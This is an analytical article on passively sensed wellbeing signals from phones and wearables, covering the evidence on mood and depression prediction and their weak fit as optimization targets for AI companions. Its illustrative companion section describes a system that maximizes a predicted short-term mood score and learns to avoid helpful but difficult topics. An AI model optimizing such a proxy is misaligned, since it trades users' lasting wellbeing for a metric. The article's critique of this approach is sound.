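# Passively sensed wellbeing signals as optimization targets for AI companions

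## What phones and wearables record, and what it means to optimize for it

Passively sensed wellbeing signals are estimates of how well a person is doing that software derives from phones, wearables, voices and conversations, without asking the person to report anything. Researchers have worked on them since the mid-2000s, under names like reality mining, digital phenotyping and personal sensing, and many have wanted a cheap way to notice mental illness early. Developers of AI companions, conversational AI systems that people use repeatedly for company, emotional support or personal advice, can use the estimates differently. A companion exchanges messages with the same person day after day, and its developer can have it favour whichever messages tend to come before a better estimate. The estimate is then an optimization target, the quantity that a system's training or decision rule is designed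 to increase.

### From raw data to a predicted score

*Cross-Platform Availability of Smartphone Sensors for Depression Indication Systems* (2025), a review of nine earlier reviews, lists 16 hardware and three software data streams that researchers have taken from phones to monitor mental health. The accelerometer, GPS, the light sensor and the call and message logs appear in all nine. Researchers use most of these streams as proxies rather than as direct inputs to a model. Motion stands in for exercise, darkness for sleep, and nearby Bluetooth devices for company. These pairings are loose; between them, the nine reviews link GPS to mobility, physical activity, sleep, circadian rhythm and social activity.

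Wristbands also record heart rate and heart rate variability, the small variations in time between heartbeats. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, found studies of suicide risk that counted first-person pronouns and emotional words in text messages, or logged screen time by type of app.

*Personal Sensing* (Mohr, Zhang and Schueller, 2017) gives the usual account of how such data become a statement about a person. Software first turns raw sensor readings into features, which are simple quantities such as the number of outgoing calls or the time of the last screen lock at night. Features are combined into behavioural markers such as sleep quality, and features and markers together are used to estimate a clinical state such as depression. Each step involves more guesswork than the one before. The paper reports that phones could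 estimate sleep duration with about 90% accuracy, which is not very surprising, since the owner of a still phone in a dark, quiet room is usually asleep. Phones measure mood and stress less directly. Voice features such as pitch and speaking rate looked promising for estimating them, but recording enough speech raised practical and ethical problems. A companion with a voice mode avoids some of the practical problems because its users already talk to it.

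Location features are among the most studied, and their definitions are simple enough to give in full. Saeb et al. (2016), in *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity*, used data from the phones of 48 students, which logged a GPS position every five minutes for ten weeks, or about 20,000 positions per student if nothing went missing. Home stay is the percentage of time at home. Location variance combines the variance of latitude with the variance of longitude, so it grows when somebody ranges widely. Circadian movement measures how strongly a person's position follows a 24-hour cycle. Entropy describes how evenly a person's time spreads over the places they go:

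H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of time at place i. Someone who splits the week evenly between two places has an entropy of 0.69. Someone who spends 90% of it at home and 10% at a shop has 0.33, and someone who never leaves home has zero.

A statistical model then converts features into a questionnaire score. For depression, *A translationally informed approach to vital signs for psychiatry* used 22 daily features from location, steps, activity and screen status. For each depression questionnaire a participant filled in, the research team computed the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the preceding seven days, giving 44 numbers to pair with one score. With enough such pairs, a learning algorithm can find the combination of features that best matches the scores, and the software can then predict a score for a week without a questionnaire.

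Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, did something similar for mood, over much shorter periods. An app on the phones of adults around St. Louis recorded location every three minutes, along with calls and screen activity, while another app sent five short surveys a day for two weeks. A temporal fusion transformer, a neural network for time series, used data from windows of one to 48 hours before each survey to predict how participants would rate their feelings. The team also collected Bluetooth scans but dropped them because 103 of the 179 participants had no Bluetooth data. A companion using this kind of pipeline would need a rule for days when half its inputs were missing.

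### What the score stands for

The questionnaires behind these predictions measure different things. The OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation (how satisfied people are with their lives on reflection), affect (feelings and emotional states) and eudaimonia (a sense of worth, meaning and purpose). Depression scales measure symptoms. Four questionnaires are most relevant here.

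| What it measures | Instrument | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary affect | Momentary self-report (EMA), several short surveys a day | Now, or the last hour | Ratings of single feelings, often from 1 to 7 |
| Depressive symptoms | Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8) | Past two weeks | Eight symptoms from 0 to 3, total 0 to 24 |
| General psychological wellbeing | WHO-5 | Past two weeks | Five statements from 0 to 5, total 0 to 25 |
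| Life satisfaction | Satisfaction With Life Scale | Life as a whole | Five statements from 1 to 7, total 5 to 35 |

In the St. Louis surveys, participants rated how content, calm, happy and enthusiastic they had felt in the last hour, and how sad, sluggish, worried and frustrated. Zhu and colleagues keep the positive and negative ratings separate because less of one does not necessarily mean more of the other. *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* uses a cut-off of 10 on the PHQ-8; at that score or above, clinically significant depression is more likely. The PHQ-9 adds a ninth question, about suicidal thoughts.

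Something that makes an evening pleasant will show up in ecological momentary assessment (EMA) answers within the hour, may or may not change a two-week symptom total, and probably won't change how a person rates their life overall. A companion gets its feedback within hours, so momentary affect (how good or bad a person feels at a given moment) is the convenient target for a developer. But most people would want a companion to support their lasting wellbeing, which includes mental health, life satisfaction and social connection over weeks or longer.

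The instruments also differ in how closely their items match what a sensor can measure. The *WHO-5 Well-being Index* (2024) includes statements about waking up fresh and rested and about feeling active and vigorous, and a wristband can measure something fairly close to both. The Satisfaction With Life Scale, published by the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues in 1985, opens with a statement that is roughly "my life is close to my ideal", and nothing a wristband measures corresponds to that.

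### Why self-report is the standard, and what is wrong with it

All four instruments rely on people's own answers. It is hard to see what else they could rely on, since no blood test measures a feeling, and a clinical interview also consists largely of what the patient tells the clinician. Machine-learning researchers call the answers that a model learns from its "ground truth". *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) traces the phrase to surveying and remote sensing, where someone could check an aerial image against the actual ground on site. Mental wellbeing cannot be checked this way, and a patient and a general practitioner may not agree on one answer.

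Self-report has well-known faults. People misremember how they felt, and Zhu and colleagues note that this recall bias especially affects clinical samples. *Design and Challenges of Mental Health Assessment Tools Based on Natural Language* (2025) points out that stigma and privacy worries lead some people to misreport, deliberately or not. People also differ in what they count as a symptom, and some describe only a couple of recent bad days instead of the past two weeks.

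Even when people answer the PHQ carefully, the same total can reflect very different symptoms. *Beyond Detection* (Adler, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 3,703 people diagnosed with major depressive disorder, which found more than 1,030 distinct combinations of symptoms. The most common combination fitted 1.8% of the sample. One person might be restless and unable to sleep while another with the same total is listless and oversleeps, and their phones would record roughly opposite patterns.

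Some answers also change from one survey to the next. In *OpenMHC* (2026), a project on wearable data, people who answered the same question twice, about 15 weeks apart, gave the same answer 92% to 98% of the time about medical conditions, but only 31% of the time about their sense of purpose. Some of the changed answers reflect real change, which a tracker should detect, and some are presumably noise, but the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

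Self-reports are still useful despite these faults, and the OECD treats them as meaningful for policy while acknowledging that people use answer scales differently. But a sensor model trained to match these answers will reproduce their faults. If the men in a training sample understate their sadness, the best-fitting model will underestimate it too, and will still look accurate when tested against more answers from the same men.

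This error is normally invisible because nobody knows real clients' true severity. *LongCounsel-8* (2026) is a rare exception because its counselling clients are synthetic and the researchers set each one's true severity. At PHQ-8 totals of 15 and above, the simulated clients' self-reports erred toward greater severity, and the researchers warn that models trained on them may pick up the bias. Real clients may err differently.

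### Reading the accuracy figures

*The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst et al., 2024) pooled earlier studies and found that people who travelled further tended to be somewhat less depressed. The correlation between distance travelled and depressive symptoms was r = −0.25, where r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. Squaring r gives the share of variation they have in common, here about 6%.

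R² is the share of variation in an outcome that a model's predictions account for. Mean absolute error is the average size of the prediction errors, in the scale's own units. Zhu and colleagues calculated both for a baseline that used no sensor data. They took each participant's average negative affect from earlier surveys and used it as the prediction for every later one. This person-mean baseline had a mean absolute error of 0.66 points on the seven-point scale and an R² of 40%. A sensor model with an R² of 40% for momentary mood may therefore only be distinguishing people who are generally cheerful from those who are not. It has to beat the baseline to show that it tracks changes in a person's mood.

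For yes-or-no outcomes such as depression, researchers mostly report the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random depressed person above a random non-depressed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Adler and colleagues report an AUC of 0.81 for a study of undergraduates at one university, but 0.55, barely better than guessing, for a larger sample from across the United States.

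An association between a sensed behaviour and mood can be between-person or within-person. A between-person association compares different people, and Terhorst and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether individuals who spend more time at home tend to be more depressed. A within-person association follows one person over time, for example to see whether they are more depressed in the weeks when they stay home more. One can be positive while the other is negative. Suppose people with long commutes are less depressed on the whole, perhaps because they have jobs. Greater distance travelled would then predict less depression across the population, even though any one commuter might feel worse in the weeks with the most driving. A companion deals with one person at a time, so the within-person association is the relevant one, but even that only predicts mood and doesn't show whether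 changing the behaviour would change it.

### Four uses of one signal

A researcher can use data on how much time people spend at home to describe groups, for example by comparing the mobility of depressed and non-depressed people in a city. A weak correlation is enough for this if the sample is large. A therapist can use the same data to track one patient, but only if it changes when that patient's condition changes. Many of the clinicians Adler and colleagues interviewed saw promise in a similar use, with passive data supplementing questionnaires and conversation.

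An app can use the same signal to trigger help, offering an exercise or alerting somebody when the data suggest that a user is doing badly. Researchers call these systems just-in-time adaptive interventions. The harm done by mistakes matters here, and an AUC does not measure it. Suppose 70 of an app's 1,000 users are depressed, and at its threshold the app flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It will flag 56 depressed users and 186 others, so about three alerts in four will be false. That many false alerts may be acceptable if the alert is a friendly message, but not if it is a phone call to the family.

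Or a system can treat time at home as the target and try to reduce it. This idea is about as old as the location research. In Northwestern University's *Your Phone Knows If You're Depressed* (2015), Saeb, who led the student study, described plans to test whether symptoms would ease if people visited more places, kept a more regular routine or used their phones less. He rightly presented this as an open question that needed its own experiment.

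Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they base on them, rather than of the test itself. He meant this to cover any way of observing consistent behaviour, so it applies to GPS traces as well as exams. He named two main threats to validity. A measure can be too narrow and leave out important parts of what it stands for, as time at home leaves out guilt and hopelessness when it is used to measure depression. It can also pick up unrelated things, which for time at home would include remote work, bad weather and a broken leg. Saeb's student data may show this second problem. At the end of the study, entropy correlated with PHQ-9 scores at −0.55 for weekend data and −0.34 for weekdays, when timetables presumably decide more of where students go, though with 38 students the difference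 could be chance.

Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that evidence for an interpretation of a score does not validate a use that builds on it, which is his most important point for companions. More ambitious claims need more support, and harmful consequences can rule out a use even when the interpretation is sound. According to the chapter *Validity* in the American testing profession's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, for example, evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not show that the test is valid for evaluating their teachers.

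Cizek objects to this usage in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, arguing that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether to use it for some purpose, which should be kept separate. The dispute is mostly about the word here, since Cizek agrees that someone who has shown what a score means must still defend its use. A fair amount of data supports the modest claim that staying at home is associated with depression, but the same data do not establish the much bigger claim that software should get people out of the house because they will then be less depressed.

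### An illustrative companion

Imagine a companion app with access to its user's phone and wristband. Every few hours it computes features from sleep, steps, places, screen use and the wording of the latest conversation. A mood model, which the developers trained on the EMA answers of some earlier group of volunteers, turns these into a predicted mood score from 1 to 7. The companion then drafts several messages: a suggestion to go for a walk, a joke, a compliment, a question about the quarrel with a sister that the user brought up yesterday. For each draft, a second model estimates what the predicted mood score will be three hours later. In symbols, the companion sends the message m that maximizes

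E[ŷ(t + 3 hours) | x(t), m]

where x(t) stands for the current features and ŷ for the mood model's output. Three hours later it compares the estimate with the score that came out, and adjusts the second model accordingly.

None of the parts is unusual, and Hume AI already sells a voice system that responds to emotional cues in speech. The user's own account of their wellbeing plays no part in the score. The developers used the volunteers' answers only once, to train the mood model. If the question about the sister leads to a difficult phone call, a bad night and a reconciliation the following week, the companion registers a drop in the score three hours after asking and becomes less likely to ask about her again.

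## How sensor data relate to depression and life satisfaction across people

The imagined companion's mood model can only work if people who feel different also behave differently in ways that a phone or wristband records. The simplest check is to compare data from many people. Researchers have done this far more often than they have followed individuals as their moods changed, so most of the evidence on these signals is between-person. Depressed and non-depressed people differ in these signals on average, but mostly by small amounts.

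### Movement and depression

*The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, a meta-analysis by Terhorst and colleagues, combined 19 studies with a total of 2,930 participants. Each study had compared location features with scores on a depression scale. The team pooled the correlations for each feature, giving more weight to the more precise studies.

| Location feature | Pooled r | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
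|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | −0.25 | −0.29 to −0.21 | −0.30 to −0.20 |
| Location variance | −0.17 | −0.26 to −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.04 |
| Entropy | −0.13 | −0.23 to −0.04 | −0.35 to 0.10 |
| Number of places | −0.11 | −0.18 to −0.03 | −0.25 to 0.04 |
| Time at home | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.27 |
| Circadian movement | −0.36 | −0.71 to 0.12 | −0.91 to 0.64 |

People with more depressive symptoms tend to travel less and stay at home more. Circadian movement has the largest average correlation with symptoms, but its confidence interval includes zero, so distance travelled is the strongest dependable feature. The correlation for distance is −0.25, which is the 6% of shared variation mentioned earlier. If distance and symptoms are both normally distributed, guessing that the less-travelled of two random people is the more depressed would be right about 58% of the time. The same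 guess based on time at home would be right only about 53% of the time, even though staying at home is the signal that best fits the popular image of depression.

The two intervals in the table are easy to confuse. A confidence interval gives a plausible range for the average correlation across all settings. A prediction interval gives a plausible range for the correlation in one new setting, with different participants, phones and software. It is wider because it includes the differences between settings as well as the uncertainty about the average:

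prediction interval ≈ r̄ ± 2√(SE² + τ²)

where r̄ is the pooled correlation, SE is its standard error and τ² is the variance of the true correlations from one setting to another. A developer who launches an app in a new country might find that time at home correlates with depression at 0.27 there, or that depressed users spend slightly less time at home than everybody else. Distance is the only location feature whose prediction interval stays on one side of zero.

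The 19 studies had a median of 72 participants. A study needs about 194 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and 79% of the studies had fewer. With 72 participants, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.23 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, any significant result from such a study is at least double the true value in magnitude, and the pooled average will be too large if researchers publish mainly their significant results.

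Terhorst and colleagues checked for publication bias with Egger's test, which measures whether small studies give systematically different results from large ones. The test was significant for six of the seven features with enough studies to run it. Distance again differs from the other features. The sign of its test result suggests that smaller studies found weaker correlations than larger ones, the opposite of what publication bias normally produces. The figure for distance is therefore probably about right, but several of the others are probably too high. The team also found no preregistration or published protocol for any of the studies, and eight of the 19 had recruited students and other young adults, whose movements may not resemble a retired person's.

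### Sleep, activity and speech

The evidence on wristbands is broader but no stronger. *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment* (Lee, Kang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 132 studies with 57,852 participants. Only 22 of them, with 6,947 participants, could be pooled, and some individual results come from far fewer people.

In five studies with 292 participants, people with depression took 4.75 minutes longer to fall asleep than people without it. In three studies with 236 participants, they spent 32 minutes longer in bed. Total sleep differed by less than three minutes, which was not significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that depression makes some people sleep too little and others too much, so the differences cancel out in the average. If so, a companion shouldn't treat longer sleep as better for everyone, because an extra hour that reflects recovery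 in some users could be a symptom of depression in others.

Daily step counts did not differ significantly either. Depressed people took fewer steps on average across three studies, but the results varied so much that the confidence interval ran from far fewer steps to considerably more. Activity counts, which add up movement over the day, were significantly lower in depressed people, by 0.71 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.09 to 1.33).

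The prediction intervals are less encouraging. For activity counts, the interval runs from −2.18 to 0.71, so a new clinic could find that its depressed patients move more than its other patients. For time to fall asleep, it runs from 0.01 to 10.27 minutes, so the difference in a new setting might be less than a second, or it might be ten minutes, which a sleep tracker could perhaps use.

Using a standard grading system for medical evidence, Lee and colleagues rated their certainty as low for time to fall asleep, time in bed and activity counts, and very low for total sleep and heart rate. Recruitment is one reason for caution, because 70 of the 73 studies that compared depressed people with controls did not report how participants differed from those who declined. People too depressed to answer a recruitment email will be missing from the data.

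Speech is probably the most interesting of the signals that the team could only describe in words, because a companion with a voice mode already collects it. Slower speech was fairly consistently associated with more severe depression, and most studies also found longer pauses. The findings on phone habits were much less consistent. Some studies found that depressed people used their phones for longer, and others found the reverse. Few calls may be a sign of isolation in an older person but uninformative in a younger one, because younger people tend to text.

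### Allowing for measurement error

The correlations may be small partly because the measurements are noisy. Phones lose GPS reception or get left at home, and people fill in questionnaires carelessly. Such random errors push a correlation towards zero even when the underlying link is strong.

Psychologists have a standard correction, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. It uses each measure's reliability, the share of its variation that is not random error:

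r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If we assume, for illustration, that the depression questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and two weeks of GPS distance has a reliability of 0.7, the corrected correlation is −0.25 / √0.56, or about −0.33, and the shared variation rises from 6% to 11%. If the reliability of distance were only 0.5, the corrected correlation would be about −0.40. Measurement error may therefore make the correlation look considerably weaker than it is, but removing that error would not make distance a close substitute for a depression score.

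The correction also only deals with random error, so it doesn't help if a group of people consistently understates its sadness. The figure of −0.33 describes how strongly movement and depression would be related if both were measured perfectly, but a companion has to make predictions from noisy data. Many of the studies lasted two weeks, so a companion could get closer to −0.33 by averaging distance over several months, but that would make it slow to detect changes.

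### Life satisfaction

Phones are worse at detecting life satisfaction than depression, because life satisfaction is a judgement, while depression has symptoms that involve the body, like fatigue and poor sleep. *Satisfaction with Life Manifests in Physical Activity Patterns Captured with Smartphones* combined four independently collected samples from several countries, 2,272 people in all, and used a learning algorithm to predict life satisfaction from 1,232 features of each person's everyday activity. In cross-validation, where the model was fitted on some participants and tested on others, the median correlation between predicted and reported satisfaction was 0.18, with the middle half of the results between 0.14 and 0.21.

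The model explained about 3% of the variation, using more than a thousand features. The most useful features described how extreme or how variable a person's activity was. The model's success also depended on personality, so the same pattern of activity was more informative about some kinds of people than others.

*Everyday Smartphone Behaviors Predict Life Outcomes* compared how well phone data and a much cheaper personality questionnaire predicted 42 outcomes. The sample was 752 people chosen to match the German population, and the questionnaire measured the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Phone data beat the questionnaire on 10% of the outcomes and roughly matched it on another 50%. They were especially good at predicting compulsive phone use, substance abuse and socioeconomic status, all of which leave fairly direct traces in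 behaviour. The questionnaire was better at predicting subjective outcomes such as wellbeing.

The comparison is biased a little in favour of personality questionnaires over phone data, because people who like to present themselves as cheerful will do so on both personality and wellbeing questionnaires, which makes the two agree more than they should. But personality changes slowly, and if it predicts wellbeing better than a record of daily behaviour does, then much of the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied people probably lies in things that a companion's messages can't change within a day.

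### What very large wearable models add

The studies so far may have been too small and their features too crude. Apple and Google have tested this by building foundation models. These models learn general patterns from huge amounts of unlabelled data, so they need relatively few labelled examples to predict a given outcome.

Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained Apple's model on 2.5 billion hours of data from about 162,000 people who had volunteered their Apple Watch and iPhone records. The model was trained to recognise which weeks of data came from the same person, using 27 hourly quantities such as steps, walking speed and resting heart rate. This task favours features that stay constant in a person, which may not be what a mood tracker needs. However, the model could still identify weeks around a respiratory infection with an AUC of 0.75.

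For depression it reached an AUC of 0.764. A simple model that used weekly averages and variability together with age, sex and body mass index reached 0.728, so the additional training brought a modest gain. A separate Apple model of raw pulse-sensor data reached 0.781, and the two together reached 0.799. These figures concern what participants had reported about their medical history when they joined the study, so they do not show that the watch could detect who was depressed in a given week.

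Google's model predicted current symptoms of depression. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained it to fill in hidden parts of each day's record, using more than a trillion minutes of data from five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users. They then tested it on separate groups of volunteers who had answered health questionnaires. Its predictions of PHQ-8 depression scores correlated with the actual scores at 0.450, compared with 0.303 for a model that used only age, sex, body mass index and race. For detecting at least mild depression, its AUC was 0.726, compared with 0.653 for the simpler model.

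A correlation of 0.450 corresponds to about 20% of the variation, far more than distance travelled alone accounts for. This is among the best evidence that wearable data contain information about depression that demographics do not. The largest version of the model had a thousand times the size and training data of the smallest, but this reduced the average error on the PHQ-8 only from 4.2 points to 3.9.

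It is also unclear what the model was detecting. It identified whether people had a job (AUC 0.912) much more accurately than whether they were depressed, so its depression estimates may rely partly on signs of a working routine. It was also better at identifying people on mental health medication (0.819) than people with mild depression, and Erturk and colleagues found that Apple's pulse model was particularly good at identifying antidepressant users. Some antidepressants change heart rate, so a model may be detecting the medication's effects as well as the illness. This is harmless if the goal is to find people with a history of depression, but it would make the score a perverse optimization target, because a user's score could improve when they stopped taking their medication.

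Neither company has released its model, which makes the results hard to check. *OpenMHC* partly tested them by rebuilding Apple's model and an earlier Google one and training both on data from a public dataset of 11,894 people. On five measures of mental wellbeing, the best models, including the rebuilt Google one, had only 1.6% less error than a simple linear model. The 95% interval for the Google model ran from −4.2% to 7.2%, so it may not have helped at all, and the rebuilt Apple model did slightly worse than the linear one. On vital signs and blood tests, the rebuilt Google model reduced the error by 27%.

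This doesn't refute the companies' results, because the public data set is far smaller than theirs and its median participant contributed only eight days of data. For about 63% of the predictions, the rebuilt Apple model had no usable week of data and fell back on the linear model. Noisy survey answers also limited how well the models could predict, since many participants changed their answers about their sense of purpose from one survey to the next. Still, a developer with a few thousand users and patchy data is in a position closer to *OpenMHC*'s than to Google's.

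### Predicting who will become depressed

All the studies above compare behaviour with current or past depression. A signal that came before the illness would be more useful, and there is some evidence for one. *Longitudinal wearable monitoring and polygenic risk for incident major depressive disorder* (Zhang, Folarin and colleagues, 2026) used data from All of Us, a large American health research programme, to follow 3,030 adults of European ancestry who wore Fitbits and had no recorded diagnosis of major depression at the start. Of these, 284 received a diagnosis after the first 180 days of monitoring.

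The team evaluated its predictions with the C-index, which works like an AUC for events that happen at different times. It is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the participant diagnosed first, counting only pairs in which one participant was diagnosed while the other was still undiagnosed. As with the AUC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A model using basic background information had a C-index of 0.637, and adding a genetic risk score raised it to 0.650. Adding each person's activity and sleep during the first 180 days raised it to 0.679, and adding monthly updates raised it to 0.703. With the wearable data, the model therefore ranked about 53 more pairs correctly in every thousand. This gain was about four times the gain from the genetic score, and nearly half of it came from the monthly updates. All these figures come from one cohort, and such models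 often do worse in a new one.

Some of the individual associations were large. People who walked about 10,900 steps a day had a 41% lower rate of new diagnoses than people who walked about 6,000. Irregular sleep was associated with a higher rate, particularly among people at high genetic risk. These associations don't establish that walking more would prevent depression, because someone who is becoming depressed may walk less long before they see a doctor. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the last six months of data before each diagnosis, and most of the associations remained. That is only partly reassuring, because many people live with depression for more than six months before being diagnosed. A painful knee or a lost job could also reduce walking and separately cause depression. The team warns against reading its step counts as causal thresholds.

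### What a weak signal is good for

Correlations of this size are enough for research on groups as long as the samples are large. With 72 participants, a correlation of −0.25 has a confidence interval of about −0.45 to −0.02, but with 10,000 the interval narrows to between −0.27 and −0.23.

Small correlations can also be more useful for screening than they look. Suppose that 10% of a population is depressed, and that a health service can contact only the 10% with the highest predicted depression scores. If the predictions correlate with true severity at 0.45, as Google's did with the PHQ-8, and both are roughly normally distributed, about 29% of the people it contacts will be depressed. That is nearly three times as many as it would find by contacting people at random, and the data cost nothing extra to collect from people who already own a watch. The service would still miss 71% of the people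 with depression, so it could not assume that someone with a low predicted score is not depressed.

Google has also tried giving such estimates to an AI health assistant. In the study by Narayanswamy and colleagues, the assistant wrote health summaries for 31 real people, and four physicians rated the summaries higher when the assistant could use the wearable model's predictions. Those predictions covered cholesterol and other conditions as well as PHQ-8 scores, so the ratings do not show whether the depression estimates helped. The team also cautions that a model of differences across a population does not model changes in one person.

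A weak signal can be good enough for screening because somebody checks the result. A person whose watch data look worrying can fill in the PHQ-8 in a couple of minutes, so a false alarm does little harm. The imagined companion would skip this check and choose its next message as if the estimate were correct.

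## How well sensors track one person's changing mood

To choose a message at six in the evening, an AI companion has to estimate whether the person feels better or worse than they did at noon. Evidence that depressed people travel less on average doesn't help much with that. Several research teams have tested how well sensors track such changes, and in the most careful tests, estimates based on sensor data were little better than assuming that people feel the way they usually do.

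### The person-mean baseline

Suppose an app has two users who rate their mood from 1 to 7. One user's ratings stay close to 3 and the other's stay close to 6. A model that always predicts 3 for the first user and 6 for the second will make small errors and have a high R², but it will never notice that either of them is having a bad day. Each rating has two parts:

mood(i, t) = average(i) + deviation(i, t)

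where i is the person and t is the time. When a companion compares several draft messages for one user, that user's average is the same for every draft and cancels out, so only the predicted deviation can affect the choice. An R² calculated across many users gives credit for both parts. If half the variation in ratings comes from differences between people's averages, a model that gets every average right and knows nothing about the deviations will have an R² of 0.5.

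A comparison with the person-mean baseline exposes this problem, because the baseline captures those averages without any sensors. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, argued that anyone who claims to track mood should have to beat it. They proposed a measure called user lift:

user lift = error of the person's own average − error of the model

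They recommended calculating it separately for each user, because a model can be slightly better than the guess on average and still be worse for many users.

To show how much the baseline matters, they used location data to predict daily stress and happiness in two public datasets, one of 15 students and the other of 31 members of a university community. Their personal models easily beat a baseline that gave everyone the same prediction, but the advantage disappeared against a personal baseline that always guessed each person's most common answer. In predicting whether a student was stressed on a given day, the models were wrong 29.09% of the time and the personal baseline 29.19%. In the second dataset, the models did 1.8 percentage points better than the personal baseline for stress and 2.2 points worse for happiness. None of the improvements was statistically significant, even though the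 models could train on days after the one they were predicting as well as days before it.

DeMasi and colleagues also reviewed published attempts to predict mood and stress from sensors, and found that only about 23% of them reported a personal baseline. They note that people's own averages account for more than 80% of the variation in some mood measures. Their own samples were small and consisted of healthy people, and they acknowledged that people with mood disorders might vary more from day to day, which would give a model more to predict. Later studies have tested this in patients.

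### From MoodScope to a national sample

The best-known early success was MoodScope, which LiKamWa and colleagues presented in 2013. They followed 32 people for two months and predicted their daily mood from calls, texts, emails, app use, web browsing and location. According to *Mood Prediction of Patients With Mood Disorders by Machine Learning*, a general model was 66% accurate, and personalizing it raised accuracy to 93%. Personalization could have done this mostly by supplying each user's average mood, but that may not be the whole explanation, because MoodScope also did considerably better than its benchmark models.

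In *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* (2016), Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues tried to repeat the result with 27 Dutch students over six weeks. The students rated their mood five times a day while an app logged their calls, texts, screen time, app use, photos and movement. The researchers fitted a separate model for each student and, like the MoodScope team, counted a prediction as correct if it fell within half a point of the student's average mood rating for that day.

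The sensor models correctly predicted how positive or negative the students felt about 76% of the time. Using each student's own average as the prediction was correct 85% of the time. For overall mood, the models were correct 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 62% for the averages, and the gap for arousal was similar. All these differences were statistically significant.

The models had more information than the averages but did worse. Asselbergs and colleagues had 53 candidate predictors and about 36 days of usable data per student. Some of those predictors will match a student's mood by chance, and a procedure that picks the best matches will pick many of these. The models improved slightly as the study went on but had not caught up with the averages by day 42. The study shows that an accuracy of 76% can mean little, but it doesn't show that MoodScope was wrong, because the team left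 out location, email and web history and excluded students with severe symptoms.

In *The accuracy of passive phone sensors in predicting daily mood*, Pratap, Atkins and colleagues (2019) studied 271 Android users from across the United States who were in a trial of apps for depression. For up to 12 weeks, participants answered two questions a day about low mood and loss of interest. The researchers trained a model on 70% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its R² was about zero, and adding phone data to demographics and an initial depression score seemed to make the predictions worse.

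The predictions improved when the model also trained on the first few weeks of data from the people it was tested on. But predictions also improved for a version that used only demographics and the initial score, which do not change from day to day. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the models were learning each person's average from the extra weeks of data.

They then built personal models for 93 participants whose mood varied enough to make this worthwhile. Each model used only phone data to distinguish days with symptoms from days without them. The median AUC was above 0.5 for 75 people, compared with about half of the 93 expected by chance, and above 0.8 for 11. This supports sensing, because a person's average cannot help to rank that person's own days.

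However, the team divided each person's days at random, so a model could learn from the days just before and just after the one it was predicting. They also replaced missing moods and phone data with the person's median for that week, which would make some days in the same week look alike. Both choices probably make the models look more accurate than they are. A companion has to predict days that haven't happened yet, and it would also need a way to identify in advance which users are among the 11.

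### Patients in Berlin

*Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test against the person mean. Its 242 participants were outpatients in Berlin about to start cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder or related conditions. Mood tracking might be most useful for people like these, and their moods might also swing more than those of healthy students.

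The patients rated their current feelings, such as sadness, anxiety, anger and shame, eight times a day for two weeks. The team averaged eight such items from each session into one negative affect score from 1 to 7. They paired each of the 19,792 scores with data from the preceding two hours, including heart rate, steps and activity from a smartwatch, location from the phone, and the weather and time of day. For most patients, the team trained the models on the first 80% of the ratings and tested them on the last 20%.

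Models that treated all patients alike had almost no predictive power. R² was 0.004 for a linear regression, 0.008 for a neural network and 0.012 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Adding fixed facts about each patient, such as age, medication and previous treatment, raised the random forest's R² to 0.177. The best model, with an R² of 0.520, combined a random forest with a personal offset that shifted all of a patient's predictions up or down.

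The best model was barely more accurate than predicting each person's mean every time. Its average error was 0.596 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.600 for the mean. The mean alone had an R² of 0.512, so the model's results would overstate the benefit of personalization if reported without this baseline.

The two R² values also show how much the model learned about changes in mood. The person mean left 1 − 0.512 = 0.488 of the variation unexplained, and the model explained another 0.008. The share of the remaining variation that it explained is

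(0.520 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.008 / 0.488 ≈ 1.6%

The improvement is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.13 (the square root of 0.016) between predicted and actual departures from a patient's usual mood. If we used a signal of that strength to guess which of two randomly chosen moments was worse for a patient, we would be right about 54% of the time, assuming roughly normal distributions.

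The team also kept 24 patients entirely out of the training data, to simulate people who have just installed an app. For these patients, the models without personal adjustment had R² values between −0.213 and 0.004. A negative R² means a model did worse than predicting the test group's average for everyone. Adding the fixed facts about patients had improved predictions for people in the training data, but it made predictions worse for the new patients.

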